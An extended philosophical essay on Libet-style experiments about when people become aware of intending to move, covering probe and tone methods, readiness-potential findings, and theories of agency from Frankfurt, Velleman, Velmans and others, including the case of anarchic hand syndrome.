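Dennett and Kinsbourne drew on an illusion in which a red spot flashes on one side of a screen and, a moment later, a green spot flashes on the other. People see a single spot that moves across and turns green on the way. The brain cannot have supplied the green part of the movement until the green spot appeared, so there are two ways to explain what people see. The brain may delay the experience until the second flash arrives, and then add the movement. Or people may experience a red spot and then a green one, with no movement, and a false memory of movement may immediately replace that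 experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne called the first explanation Stalinesque, after show trials with invented evidence, and the second Orwellian, after the rewriting of the archives in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Both explanations predict the same reports. People who see the illusion cannot tell which is right by examining their own experience, because it seems the same either way. Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that, over such short intervals, there is no fact about which one is right. The deeper reason is that the brain has no single place where information arrives and becomes conscious. Different regions finish processing different information at different times, and the results also affect speech, memory and movement at different times.

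Suppose that, from 250 ms before the woman presses the key, activity in her brain could speed her reaction to a click. From 150 ms before, it would let her hold back if the phone rang, and from 50 ms before, she could say "yes" if asked whether she was about to press. A few tenths of a second after the press, her memory settles on a date for the urge. Dennett and Kinsbourne would say that someone who knew all this would have nothing left to find out about when she became conscious of the urge. They could accept that W moves when a beep comes late, because for them W is a date that the brain assigns, and the brain can assign it after the event, as someone can write a letter on Thursday and date it Monday.

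The natural reply is that two explanations can differ even if both fit all the available evidence. A particular oak had an exact number of leaves at noon yesterday, though nobody will ever know it. Similarly, if there is something it is like to feel an urge, the feeling lasts for some stretch of time, whatever the person later reports. Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, rely on something like this when they argue that late awareness is an artefact of Libet's clock, since a method can get the time of awareness wrong only if awareness had an actual time.

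Dennett and Kinsbourne can answer that somebody could have counted the leaves, whereas even a complete record of the woman's brain would not reveal when the feeling began. But the record would reveal this if a theory ever identified the feeling with a particular brain process. So the disagreement is about whether anyone could identify consciousness in the brain without ultimately relying on what people report. Nobody has done so yet, but that is a poor reason to think it impossible.

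A middle position seems the most plausible of the three. Haggard suggests that an intention may be spread out in time, as a spoken syllable is. People hear a syllable as happening nearer to its centre than to its physical start, and they may do the same when they have to give a single moment for an intention. An experience that builds up gradually has no exact first moment of the kind Libet was looking for, but it still has an approximate time, so some reports of it can be more accurate than others.

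### What is left of conscious agency on each view

If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, it makes no sense to ask whether the woman's awareness came 50 ms before the command or 50 ms after it. Libet's conclusion that awareness comes too late would then fail for movements like hers, and so would the everyday account that a conscious intention to press now comes first and sends the command. The argument doesn't affect conscious guidance of longer actions, which depends on intervals of seconds or minutes. The woman was certainly conscious of agreeing to take part before she pressed anything. Nor does the argument affect the corrections people make to a reach without noticing that the target moved, since these involve no awareness whose timing could be in question.

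If the experience occurs at a definite time that reports capture badly, conscious initiation remains possible but untested. W, the reported time of awareness, cannot confirm it or rule it out, because the known errors in W are about as large as the interval between W and the command. This weakens the argument from Libet's results against conscious agency, but it doesn't support the everyday account.

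The most damaging possibility for that account is that the woman had no earlier experience and inferred after pressing the key that she must have decided to. Nothing conscious would then have started the command. She would still be an agent on the standard theory of action, which does not require awareness. But there would be doubt about the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's thesis, in *Intention* (1957), that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves, since dating a decision by a beep is a kind of observation. However, in Banks and Isham's experiment, a beep that came 60 ms late misled participants only about *when* they had decided, not about whether they had pressed the button themselves.

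## Are people aware of an intention before they notice it unprompted?

People who use Libet's clock report their intention after they have moved, so the movement can influence the answer. The probe method avoids this by interrupting participants before they press a key and asking whether they were about to. With this method, awareness of an intention appears more than a second before the movement, compared with about a fifth of a second with the clock. If the earlier time is right, people have access to their intentions well before the motor command goes out, and Libet's participants had access to theirs for some time before they noticed them.

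### Timing an intention by missing tones

Matsuhashi and Hallett introduced the method in 2008. As Gavenas and colleagues describe it, participants made spontaneous movements while tones sounded at random moments. If they were already preparing to move when they heard a tone, they had to cancel the movement. Otherwise they had to ignore the tone. They did not have to read a clock or remember when anything happened.

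Suppose the woman does this for an hour, and a researcher then sorts the tones by how long before a key press each one sounded. If she had ignored the tones, about as many would have sounded one second before a press as two seconds before. But if she can tell that she is preparing to press when a tone sounds, she cancels the press, so there is no press to match with that tone. The count therefore dips over the period in which she could tell that she was preparing. It recovers just before the press, because tones that come too late for her to cancel the press are still counted.

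The start of the dip, which Matsuhashi and Hallett called T, came about 1.4 seconds before the movement. To explain why T is so much earlier than W, they proposed that preparation passes two levels as it builds up. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard set out the model in *Action fluency and conscious intention*:

- Below the *latent threshold*, a person who is asked finds no intention to move.
- Between the latent threshold and a higher *spontaneous threshold*, a person who is asked finds an intention, but would not have noticed it otherwise.
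- Above the spontaneous threshold, the person notices the intention without being asked.

On this model, T and W are both correct, because the tone measures the latent threshold and the clock measures the spontaneous one. Using the average times, the woman would have an intention for about 1.2 seconds that she could report if prompted but had not yet noticed. T is also earlier than the start of the readiness potential (RP), which Libet placed 550 ms before movement in unplanned series. Some writers therefore think T reverses his order of events, in which the RP starts before the conscious intention. That comparison is shaky because the start of the RP is hard to define.

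T depends on two assumptions that Gavenas and colleagues question. One is that people can tell instantly whether they are preparing. Suppose the woman starts preparing 1.1 seconds before a press and needs 0.3 seconds after a tone to work out whether she is preparing. If a tone sounds 1.4 seconds before the press, she will have started preparing by the time she has an answer, so she cancels. The dip then begins 1.4 seconds before the press, 0.3 seconds too early.

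The other assumption is that checking for an intention does not disturb preparation for the movement. If a tone that a participant ignores still delays her next press, the delay lengthens the interval between the tone and the press and shifts the whole count.

A missing press is also ambiguous, because the participant may have cancelled it or may not have been going to press. In *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar, 2016), participants looked at landscape photographs and pressed a button with either thumb to move on to the next one. To distinguish the two cases, the screen asked whether they had cancelled a press whenever a trial ended without one.

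If random fluctuations help carry brain activity to a threshold, as in the accumulator model, the only definite events are the start of the trial and the threshold crossing just before the movement. Nothing in particular has to happen 1.4 seconds before the movement. Activity could also rise far enough for the woman to say "yes, I was about to press" and then fall back, so that without the tone she would have gone on waiting. Schurger's 2018 version of the model does include a lower threshold that triggers an intention when activity crosses it, so the accumulator and the two thresholds are not strictly incompatible. But activity need not cross that lower threshold at a reliable time before the movement.

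### Does the readiness potential go with the reports?

If the latent threshold is a level of the readiness potential (RP), the RP should be larger when people say they were about to move than when they say they were not. Two studies seemed to confirm this.

In the experiment reported in *Latent awareness* (Parés-Pujolràs, Kim and colleagues, 2019), participants pressed a key whenever they felt like it while letters appeared on a screen. Occasionally a letter was orange, and they had to press at once if they were already preparing to. The EEG showed a drift resembling the readiness potential (RP) before the orange letters that people responded to, and none before the others.

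The other study, *Preparation and execution of voluntary action both contribute to awareness of intention* (Schultze-Kraft, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues, 2020), used EEG to time the cue rather than giving it at random. A computer analysed each participant's EEG in real time and gave the cue either when it detected an RP or when it detected none. People were more likely to report an intention when an RP was present. The researchers concluded that carrying out the movement also contributes to the awareness, which fits the results with delayed beeps.

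Gavenas and colleagues suspected that both results came from the last moments before a movement. In the 2019 experiment, a press after an orange letter counted as a report of preparing to press. But some of those presses may have been spontaneous and already too far along to stop, and an RP comes before any spontaneous press. In the 2020 experiment, the computer was probably responding to the late part of the RP, when the movement was close, because an earlier system that used many electrodes could predict a movement from the EEG only about 0.6 seconds ahead, with 78% accuracy. The RP typically begins more than 1.5 seconds ahead.

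To test this, the researchers asked 24 students to wait about three seconds in each trial and then press the space bar whenever they liked, without counting. A tone sounded before the press in about 39% of trials. Participants had to stop completely when they heard it, whether or not they had been preparing to move. A second later, a screen asked, "Were you preparing to move when the tone occurred?", and they answered yes, no or unsure with the other hand. The researchers treated presses within 200 ms of the tone as too late to stop.

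| Outcome when a tone sounded | Share of these trials |
|---|---|
| "Yes, I was preparing" | 27% |
| "No" | 40% |
| "Unsure" | 9% |
| Pressed anyway, too late to stop | 24% |

The researchers analysed the EEG of the 20 participants who had a visible RP before ordinary presses. They found no difference between "yes" and "no" trials in the 250 ms before the tone, and the Bayes factor of 0.091 is strong evidence that there was none. In the trials where people could not stop, the EEG before the tone looked almost exactly like the RP before an ordinary press.

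When the researchers mixed the unstoppable trials in with the "yes" trials, an RP-like drift appeared before "yes". The mixing alone could produce such a drift, because unstoppable trials made up nearly half of the mixed group. Even if the true "yes" trials had no RP, the combined average would show almost half of a normal one.

The evidence on whether "yes" differs from "no" is stronger than the evidence on whether "yes" trials lack an RP. Each participant gave only about 20 "yes" answers, and the comparison of average voltage in "yes" and unstoppable trials was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 1.6. The slopes differed more clearly, with voltage falling much more steeply before the tone in unstoppable trials than in "yes" trials. It fell only slightly, and about equally, in "yes" and "no" trials.

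The 2019 team reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up study, which Gavenas and colleagues discuss. Participants made spontaneous presses with one hand and reported awareness with the other, so the two kinds of press could not be confused. The RP was no longer larger before reports of awareness. The team suspected that some presses they had previously counted as reports were spontaneous ones that participants were not yet aware of preparing.

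### An answer that comes from after the question

Participants in the 2025 experiment were not simply guessing, since they rarely said they were unsure and said "yes" more often the later in the trial the tone came. So Gavenas and colleagues needed to explain how people could answer sensibly when the RP before the tone was the same whether they answered "yes" or "no".

The simulations ran 10,000 trials with each of several models. In one version, a simulated person answers "yes" or "no" according to how high activity is when the tone sounds. Average activity is then higher before "yes" than before "no", whichever accumulator produces it, because activity that is high now was usually high a moment ago. The classic reading of the readiness potential (RP) also predicts a difference, but the real data showed none.

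In the other version, the person's answer depends on whether activity rises or falls during the 200 ms *after* the tone. The idea comes from research on perception, where people's confidence in a judgment seems to depend partly on evidence that arrives after they have made it. In the stochastic accumulator, each random step is independent of the last, so whether activity rises after the tone depends very little on how high it was before. Average activity before the tone is therefore almost the same for "yes" and "no" answers, as it was in the experiment. In the linear ballistic accumulator, activity that rises steeply after the tone was also rising steeply before it, so the averages differ.

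If the stochastic version is right, the woman's "yes" would tell the experimenter something about her brain, but it would depend on what happened after the question, not on an intention she already had when she heard it.

The model has some weaknesses. When the researchers gave the accumulator the slowly varying noise that Schurger had proposed as more realistic, it predicted a difference before the tone in both versions. The successful model also predicts that the EEG should move in opposite directions after the tone in "yes" and "no" trials. The researchers did not see this, possibly because the brain's much larger response to the sound hid it. And if people base their answers on something other than the RP, all the accumulators fit, including the linear one. Gavenas and colleagues think this last possibility is more likely, which means the experiment can do little to settle which accumulator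 is correct.

The main candidate for that other signal is the beta rhythm, brain activity that repeats roughly 12 to 30 times a second and weakens over the motor cortex before a movement. In the 2025 experiment, the slower part of the rhythm was weaker before "yes" than before "no". The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004), but its Bayes factor of 0.71 was inconclusive. The follow-up to the 2019 study provides better support, because there too reports of readiness were associated with a weaker beta rhythm and not with the RP.

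People may also use cues unrelated to their motor system. A participant who knows she usually presses after about four seconds could infer, when a tone comes at 3.9 seconds, that she must have been about to press. In the follow-up, people rated their readiness higher the longer it had been since their last press, but the beta rhythm still predicted the ratings after the researchers controlled for this.

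### Typing the next word

People may have little to notice about pressing a key at an arbitrary moment, so Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard wanted to study an action with a purpose and an intention that people could easily recognise. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, they gave fast typists one minute to type as many examples as possible of a category, such as animals. Each typist did this for 24 categories. Between some of the words, a tone sounded and the question "Were you about to type your next word?" appeared on the screen. Typists who said yes had to type the word or say that they had forgotten it.

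The tone interrupted the typing, so the researchers used each person's uninterrupted gaps between words to estimate when the next word would have begun. These gaps averaged 2.8 seconds in the first experiment and 2.2 in the second, and grew longer as the minute went on and people ran out of ideas. The researchers then calculated how the chance of a "yes" rose as the estimated start of the word approached, and took the point where it reached 50% as the time of awareness.

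This came 1.08 seconds before the estimated start in the first experiment, with 23 people, and 1.30 seconds before it in the second, with 28. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, at 0.4 to 1.8 seconds and 0.8 to 1.8 seconds. When the researchers used simulations to correct for bias in the procedure, the estimates moved to about 1.9 and 1.8 seconds. Because these corrections were half a second or more, the exact figures deserve little weight, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly with times from the clock.

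The EEG analysis in the second experiment included 26 people. An RP-like drift appeared in the second before the tone, and it was stronger when people went on to say "yes". The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.53, meaning the average difference between "yes" and "no" was about half its standard deviation across participants. The beta rhythm was slightly weaker before "yes", but the difference was not statistically significant. These results are close to the reverse of those from the 2025 experiment.

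Oddly, the RP-like drift was strongest over the front of the brain, further forward than the usual RP. It was also larger than the RP before words that no tone interrupted. Random tones catch preparation at different stages, so averaging over them should give a blurred and smaller version of the normal signal. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drift was larger because the tones were more likely to fall in long gaps between words, which tend to have larger RPs.

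### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What people did when interrupted | Did a larger RP go with "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues | Pressed at once if already preparing | Yes |
| Schultze-Kraft and colleagues | Reported whether they had an intention | Yes |
| Gavenas and colleagues | Stopped, then answered a question | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Stopped typing, then answered a question | Yes |

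Unstoppable movements are a good explanation for the 2019 result, since the link with the RP vanished when the same laboratory separated reports from spontaneous presses. They probably explain the 2020 result too, though that argument relies on what other EEG systems can detect. They are a poor explanation for the typing result, because participants who could not stop typed part of a word instead of "yes" or "no", and the researchers excluded those responses. Such responses made up only 2.4% of the answers in the second experiment, whereas 24% of the tones in the 2025 experiment came too late to stop a press.

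The results may also differ because the studies used different baselines, the reference periods against which EEG voltage is measured. Gavenas and colleagues used a period at least two seconds before the tone, while Huang and colleagues used the last 10 ms before it. With the later baseline, the analysis measures how far the voltage moved during the preceding second rather than its level at the tone. But Gavenas and colleagues also compared the slopes of the voltage, which don't depend on the baseline, and found no difference between "yes" and "no" in those either.

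A better explanation is that the two questions are about different things. The woman with one key knows from the start of the trial what she is going to do but not when, so "Were you preparing to move?" is only about timing. A typist trying to think of animals does not yet know what she is going to type. She will say that she was about to type if she has just thought of "otter", and that she was not if she is still searching, so her "yes" may mean only that she has found a word.

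Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate finding a word from preparing to type it. Two of their findings fit the idea that the search contributed to their results. People said "yes" more often early in the minute, when words come easily, and the RP-like drift was strongest over the front of the brain, which helps with such searches. The charity experiment by Maoz and colleagues found little or no RP before choices that people had reasons for. If typing "otter" rather than "frog" is such a choice, an unusually large RP before it would be surprising, so the drift may be a different signal that resembles the RP.

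This reading makes the early times in the typing experiment less surprising, but they still matter. A person who thinks of "otter" a second before typing it is aware of what she is about to do before the command for the first letter goes out. The everyday account of action requires this kind of awareness, which seems to be ordinary for actions whose content people have to work out. The experiment did not test whether this awareness also starts the typing.

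### Does asking create the awareness?

If the woman says "yes" when a tone interrupts her, she may already have been aware of her intention, or the question may have made her look for one and become aware of it only then. Huang and colleagues think people notice an intention more easily when asked about it, though they also suggest that the early times may differ from W because the movement distorts reports people make afterwards.

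If a friend asks for your sister's birthday, you can answer at once, though you weren't conscious of the date a moment earlier. If the friend asks whether your chair is pressing against your back, you can also answer at once, but you plausibly felt the pressure faintly all along. A latent intention could be like either, so someone who answers "yes" when prompted may or may not have been conscious of the intention beforehand.

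The difference matters for the everyday account. Suppose the woman could have reported her intention 1.4 seconds before the press, but nobody asked. If the intention was like the pressure of the chair, she was conscious of it before the command, and it could have started the press. If it was like the birthday, her press would have begun without a conscious intention, as on Libet's interpretation, although she could have become conscious of her intention if asked.

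To test whether asking people about their intentions affects the result, an experiment needs some trials in which nobody asks. In *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time*, Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2019) compared four conditions. In each, participants moved their right hand at a moment of their choice between five and ten seconds into the trial. In the first condition they did nothing else, in the second they also heard tones, in the third they reported how vivid their intention had been, and in the fourth they responded to tones as in the Matsuhashi task. This kind of design can show whether tones and questions alter brain activity before a movement, but not what people were aware of when nobody asked, because the only way to find that out is to ask them.

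*Tuning into the brain* (2025) argues that the readiness potential (RP) does not cause an intention or the experience of one, but may instead contribute to reports of intentions or, in some experiments, trigger them. In the 2020 experiment, for example, detecting an RP triggered the cue that asked for a report.

The best evidence that people find something that was already there comes from brain activity before the tone, since the tone cannot have affected it. In the typing experiment, the word people named showed the researchers which hand would have typed its first letter, and activity was already lopsided towards that hand in the second before the tone. The effect was modest (d = 0.40), and it fell short of significance in the 20 people whose data the researchers could reanalyse with a different electrical reference. If it holds up, the typists had begun to prepare a particular word before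 anyone asked about it, though the question could still have made them aware of the plan. Gavenas and colleagues make the same point about the beta rhythm, which may reflect a state of preparation that people can consult when asked but are not conscious of until then.

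## Who acts when awareness comes late?

If a typist's brain has begun to prepare "otter" before she is conscious of a plan to type it, one description is that her brain made the plan and she found out later. Many people describe Libet's results this way. New Humanist's *bad news for free will* gives his conclusion as "Our brains decide for us", and *Is Free Will an Illusion?* quotes the writer Sam Harris, who tells readers that "your brain has already determined what you will do". Both sentences treat the person and the brain as separate agents, so that whatever the brain did, the person did not do.

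### The argument in steps

Suppose that the woman's motor command does go out before she is conscious of intending to press the key now. The argument that her brain decided, and not she, then runs as follows:

1. An event in the woman's brain settled that she would press the key now.
2. She was not conscious of an intention to press now until after that event.
3. So no conscious intention to press now settled it, because a cause cannot come after its effect.
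4. A person settles something only if one of the person's conscious intentions settles it.
5. So the woman did not settle that she would press now.
6. If an event in her brain settled it and she did not, then her brain decided it.
7. So her brain decided to press the key, and she did not.

The second premise is uncertain for key presses but much more certain for the corrections people make while reaching and for finger movements they never notice. The argument therefore needs an answer even if the premise turns out to be false for key presses.

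People who make the argument rarely state premise 4, which identifies the acting self with the conscious self. Without it, the event in the woman's brain could be part of her deciding. Hertzberg, in *The Psychology of Volition*, finds a version of this premise in the design of Libet's experiment. Libet assumed that acting voluntarily means experiencing a decision at a particular moment. Without that assumption, his result would have surprised nobody, since nobody doubted that something distinctive happens in the nervous system just before a movement.

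Hertzberg also thinks the assumption made Libet's instructions peculiar. A participant told to "let the urge to act appear" can either produce an urge and watch it move the fingers, or wait for one to appear and not stop it. Either way, part of the supposedly voluntary act happens to the participant.

Some scientists worry instead that brain activity fully determines our decisions. Fischborn quotes John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on the fMRI study of choices, as saying that the findings challenge the intuition that it does not. This is the old problem of free will and determinism. The timing of awareness makes no difference to it, because brain activity could determine a decision even if the conscious intention came a full second before the command.

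### Can a brain decide?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker reject the conclusion that the brain decided. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), they argue that people decide things and brains do not. They call the contrary view the mereological fallacy, after the study of parts and wholes, because it attributes to a part what makes sense only of the whole. An aeroplane needs its engines to fly, but it is the aeroplane that flies. Similarly, a person needs a brain to weigh things up, announce a decision, and stick to it or go back on it, but the brain itself does none of these things.

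Coelho (2021), in *Brain as agent and conscious mind as action guide*, takes the opposite view. He holds that the brain is the agent and that consciousness is a property it uses to guide its actions. On his account, the woman's brain consciously intends to take part in the experiment and consciously chooses when to press. Her brain decided, and it would be false to add that she did not, because Coelho thinks there is no person apart from the brain. This leads to some strange descriptions. He imagines a tourist's brain that ignores a guard's warning about a dangerous area, walks on and is murdered, though surely the murderer killed the tourist.

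Bennett and Hacker are right about ordinary usage, but scientists can give a word a technical meaning. Schurger and colleagues use "decision" for a threshold crossing, which need not mislead anyone if they say so. The argument can also be made without the word, by saying that an unconscious event in the woman's brain settled that she would press and that she learned of it afterwards. This doesn't involve the brain deciding anything, but it still seems to give the woman no role. So Bennett and Hacker rule out the brain as a rival decision-maker, but they do not show that *she* decided.

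Hornsby, in *Agency and Alienation*, explains why the person seems to disappear. She starts with David Hume, who noted that when we move a limb at will, the first effects occur in the muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", a fluid once thought to run through the nerves. He concluded that we have power only over those spirits and not over our limbs. Hornsby then imagines Jane, who receives a full account of the electrical and chemical events behind a raised arm, with no mention of the organism in which they occur. Jane can now explain how the arm came to move, but the account includes no one moving it. Hornsby thinks this is because nothing inside a skull is the kind of thing that could move its arm for a reason.

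The timeline of a key press is like Jane's account. It has rows for the readiness potential (RP) and the muscles but none for the woman who presses the key. Her absence is no evidence that she did nothing. But a timeline of a seizure would also leave her out, and in a seizure she does nothing. Hornsby answers that a person who intentionally raises an arm exercises a capacity to raise it at will. She admits that this is circular and does not offer it as an analysis.

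### Is the unconscious part of me also me?

Velmans objects to premise 4. He grants that preconscious processes, which precede and produce an experience, select our actions. But he holds that the agent includes these processes as well as the conscious sense of self, so a press they start is still the woman's own. He imagines a defendant who pleads that his brain made the criminal decision before he was conscious of it. The judge accepts that the conscious decision is not guilty and adds, "we will have to jail your brain".

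The woman's brain and gut digest her lunch unconsciously. If everything unconscious in her belongs to the agent, digesting lunch looks like one of her acts, which is an obvious difficulty.

Velmans can answer this, because he does not count every process in a person as voluntary. Voluntary acts involve a choice between options. They are flexible and can be novel, and the person controls them. The preconscious processes behind them select an option based on the person's needs and goals and the likely consequences. The woman cannot speed up her digestion when she is late for a meeting, for example. Digestion has none of these features in the relevant sense, so it isn't something she does.

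This answer works, but it makes Velmans's reply depend on the marks of the voluntary as well as on his wide notion of the self. That notion shows only that an unconscious process *can* be part of the agent's acting. We need the marks to determine which processes are, and we have to interpret them carefully. The immune system is flexible and produces novel responses, since it selects among an enormous number of possible antibodies and can respond to a virus that no human body has met before. But nobody fights off a cold as an action, because the immune response lacks any suitable connection with what the person knows and wants. Someone who badly wants to keep a virus for a medical trial cannot hold back her antibodies for that reason.

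Velmans also appeals to how actions feel. Libet's participants felt that their movements were voluntary, whereas people with Parkinson's disease do not feel that way about their muscular twitches. He thinks such feelings usually represent the underlying processes accurately. He doesn't claim that a feeling makes an act free, and he notes that someone may feel free to move a phantom limb. The feeling is therefore only evidence, and it is still unclear what it is evidence of.

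### Does every decision need a conscious start?

The philosopher Neil Levy raised a different objection in 2005. He argued that nobody could meet the demand for conscious control over their decisions, however their brain worked. People control what they do by making decisions. If the woman must also consciously control the making of her decision to press the key, she must first consciously decide to make it. That earlier decision must also be under her conscious control, so she needs another before it, and so on without end, which means she could never press the key. *Neuroscientific Threat to Free Will as Non-Veridicality of Agentive Experience* (Ota, 2020) describes Levy's objection and tries to answer it.

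Levy's argument would have to be wrong if it ruled out control of every kind. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without needing anything else to control how it does so, and a driver controls a car by turning the wheel without needing a separate act to control the turning. The regress starts only if we add the principle that people control something only when they also control whatever they control it with, which ordinary control does not require. People can exert some control over their own deciding, for instance by resolving to sleep on a job offer, without first having to decide to make that resolution.

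Ota answers that requiring a conscious decision is a weaker demand than the one Levy attacks, because a decision can be conscious without the person having consciously decided to make it. This seems right, and premise 4 requires only that the decision be conscious. Levy's regress is therefore a good reply to the objection that our conscious decisions have unconscious causes, but not to the objection that the motor command came before any conscious decision.

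Alfred Mele's reply has the same limit. As Ota reports, Mele points out that a process can have several initiators, some more direct than others. An unconscious event might start a process in which a conscious decision then starts the movement, so the decision would still have a causal role. But this reply helps only if the decision comes before the motor command.

Levy has another argument that does bear on the weaker demand. Yoshida (2008), in *Seminar "Reading Levy's Neuroethics"*, reports on a chapter where Levy asks what we would gain if consciousness could intervene in our decisions up to the last microsecond. Levy distinguishes *weighing* reasons, or finding out how much they matter given our values and plans, from *weighting* them, or giving them an importance they did not already have. A consciousness that intervened independently would be weighting reasons, and because that would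 be arbitrary, Levy thinks it would make us less free.

Suppose a woman is leaning towards a job in another city because of the salary. If she remembers that her father is ill and turns the job down, she has weighed her reasons better. If her consciousness just doubled the weight she gave the salary, without any basis in her values, she would have no reason to be grateful for it. Levy is persuasive about this. But the remembering may well have to be conscious, so his argument counts against consciousness as a separate power that overrules our reasons, and not against consciousness helping us weigh them. His argument also helps little with the key press, where no moment is better than another, so any choice is arbitrary.

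### Guidance instead of a starting point

None of these replies explains what makes a movement the agent's. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that an action differs from a mere movement because the agent guides it while it takes place, not because of what happened beforehand.

As Carter sets out the view, a movement is *purposive* if it adjusts to compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course. An action is a purposive movement that the agent guides. The widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive, but it is not an action because the person does not guide it.

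Guidance need not involve doing anything. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never brakes or turns the wheel. The car is still under his guidance, even though gravity started the movement and keeps it going, because he is ready and able to intervene.

On this account, it doesn't matter much whether the woman's command to press goes out before she is aware of it. While she waits at the desk, she is ready to hold off if the phone rings or the experimenter tells her to stop. Random fluctuations may determine the exact moment of the press, as gravity determines the speed of the car. She does most of her guiding before the press, while she can still stop.

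The finger movements that people made without noticing while they counted backwards in threes may well be actions too. Nobody tested whether the participants would have stopped if a finger had touched something hot or an experimenter had asked them to keep still, but they very likely would have.

The weak point is the phrase "the agent guides". Frankfurt needs a difference between a person guiding a movement and a mechanism in the person guiding it, and the example of the pupils illustrates this difference without explaining it. He also can't use the easiest explanation, that guidance requires deliberation or self-awareness, because spiders presumably lack both. He thinks a spider is active when it walks but not when a boy moves its legs with strings, and that this is the same contrast we find in people. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in recent theories built on Frankfurt's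 view and recommends returning to Anscombe's approach, on which actions differ from mere bodily movements by their nature.

Bayne argues that a person counts as acting only if the representation guiding the movement is suitably integrated with the person's intentions, commitments and beliefs. This condition would exclude the responses of the pupils, gut and immune system. A simpler version could apply to a spider, whose walking depends on what it senses and needs. Integration comes in degrees, so some cases will probably be borderline.

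### A hand that its owner disowns

The hardest test is anarchic hand syndrome, a rare neurological condition in which one of a person's hands makes purposeful movements the person does not intend. It follows damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and to the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

In a 1991 passage that Ota quotes, Sergio Della Sala and colleagues describe a patient who had just said she would wait for her steaming cup of tea to cool. Her right hand picked it up and brought it to her mouth anyway, and she needed her left hand to put it back on the table. Bayne lists other cases in which the hand grasped door knobs, or took hold of the steering wheel while the patient was driving. Patients say that the hand "will not do what I want it to do" or that it "has a mind of its own". They learn what it is doing by watching, much as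 they would learn what somebody else was doing.

The movements look like actions from the outside. Lifting a full cup to the mouth takes constant adjustment, so the movements are purposive in Frankfurt's sense. They also come from processes in the patient's own brain, which is a problem for Velmans if his reply depends only on those processes being part of the agent. The movement even fits one of her desires, since she presumably wanted the tea, but it doesn't fit her knowledge that the tea was too hot or her intention to wait.

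Bayne holds that objects in view, such as a cup or a door knob, trigger these movements independently of what the patient believes and intends. That makes them more like the movements a surgeon produces by stimulating the motor cortex. He thinks Dr Strangelove, whose arm keeps rising in a Nazi salute in Stanley Kubrick's film, is a misleading example because nothing in view triggers the salute. Frankfurt's account supports the same conclusion, since the patient does not guide her right hand and can only restrain it from outside, as she might catch a child's wrist.

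Anarchic movements can be compared with weak-willed, or akratic, actions, in which people act against their own better judgement. Someone who has given up sugar may "find himself" eating a doughnut at an office party. His hand, like the patient's, has done something he had resolved not to do.

But Bayne points out two differences. The man experiences the action as coming from himself, which is why he feels guilty about it. He would also have kept his hands in his pockets if someone had told him that the doughnut was poisonous or offered him a million dollars to leave it alone. Bayne knows of no evidence that such warnings or offers would affect an anarchic hand, and the patient might have to sit on hers to keep it still. From his account, though, clinicians don't seem to have tested this. A study that offered patients rewards for keeping the hand still would help check his claim.

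The comparison also shows that late awareness is a poor test of whose act a movement is. The man may become aware of reaching for the doughnut only as his hand moves, and the patient may notice her hand at about the same point. But unlike the patient, he would have held back or stopped if he had a good enough reason to, whether or not he was aware of reaching when he began.

### Does the agent need a role of its own?

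David Velleman thinks the right beliefs and desires can cause a movement without the agent taking part in it. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), he imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. He raises his voice, takes offence, and the friendship ends. Afterwards he realises that old grievances had made him want to end it and had shaped everything he said. His desire produced the break, but he may feel that it was his resentment speaking, not him.

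On the standard theory, the belief and desire are enough to make this an action. Velleman asks what is missing. According to Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, Frankfurt's first answer to a similar question was that agents *identify* with some of their desires by wanting those desires to move them. An unwilling addict, for example, wants heroin but does not want to act on that desire. Gary Watson replied that a person can also fail to identify with a second-order desire. This starts a regress like Levy's, because each desire that is supposed to make another desire the agent's own needs a further desire to make it the agent's own.

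To solve this problem, Velleman looks for a motive that agents cannot step back from. He proposes the desire to act in accordance with reasons, where a reason is something that makes an action intelligible to the person doing it. Someone who asks whether this desire is a good one is looking for reasons, and so is already moved by it. Velleman says the agent plays a part when this desire adds its force to one motive over another, but in the quarrel the resentment took effect without it.

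Speaks argues that Velleman conflates two desires. People plausibly cannot lose the desire to act for *some* reason without ceasing to be agents, but that desire cannot determine which of several competing reasons they act on. A desire to act for the *best* reasons could determine this, but people can lose it and still be agents. The man with the doughnut acts for a reason, since doughnuts taste good, but not for what he thinks is the best reason. He is therefore fully the agent if that requires only the first desire, but not if it requires the second. Hornsby, more radically, thinks that we will not need a mental state to stand in for the agent if we stop looking for the agent among a person's mental states.

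Velleman's account requires more awareness than Frankfurt's. If a reason has to make the action intelligible to the agent, the agent needs some grasp of what they are doing and why. The woman has this grasp when she presses the key, because she knows she agreed to press it. She need not be conscious of each motor command before it goes out. The people who moved their fingers while counting backwards had no such grasp. Frankfurt would probably call those movements theirs, while Velleman would say the movements fall short of full agency. The two views need not conflict, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats purposeful activity such as the spider's and the autonomous acts of self-conscious people as different levels of action.

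### Is the experience of acting false?

Ota's version of Libet's challenge does not need premise 4. He asks whether our experience of acting is accurate. The patients with parietal stimulation showed that such an experience can be false. Ota thinks that if motor commands really do precede awareness, ours is false more generally, because we experience an action as "created within consciousness" when it began outside consciousness. He concludes that our actions are not freely willed *in the way we experience them*.

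Ota's evidence is what Libet's participants reported. They felt in conscious control of whether to move, felt no outside pressure about when, and said that each urge came "out of nowhere". Ota believes that bigger decisions feel the same. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Kane, in which a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley and has to choose between helping and going on. Whichever she does, she will experience the choice as one she made in conscious thought.

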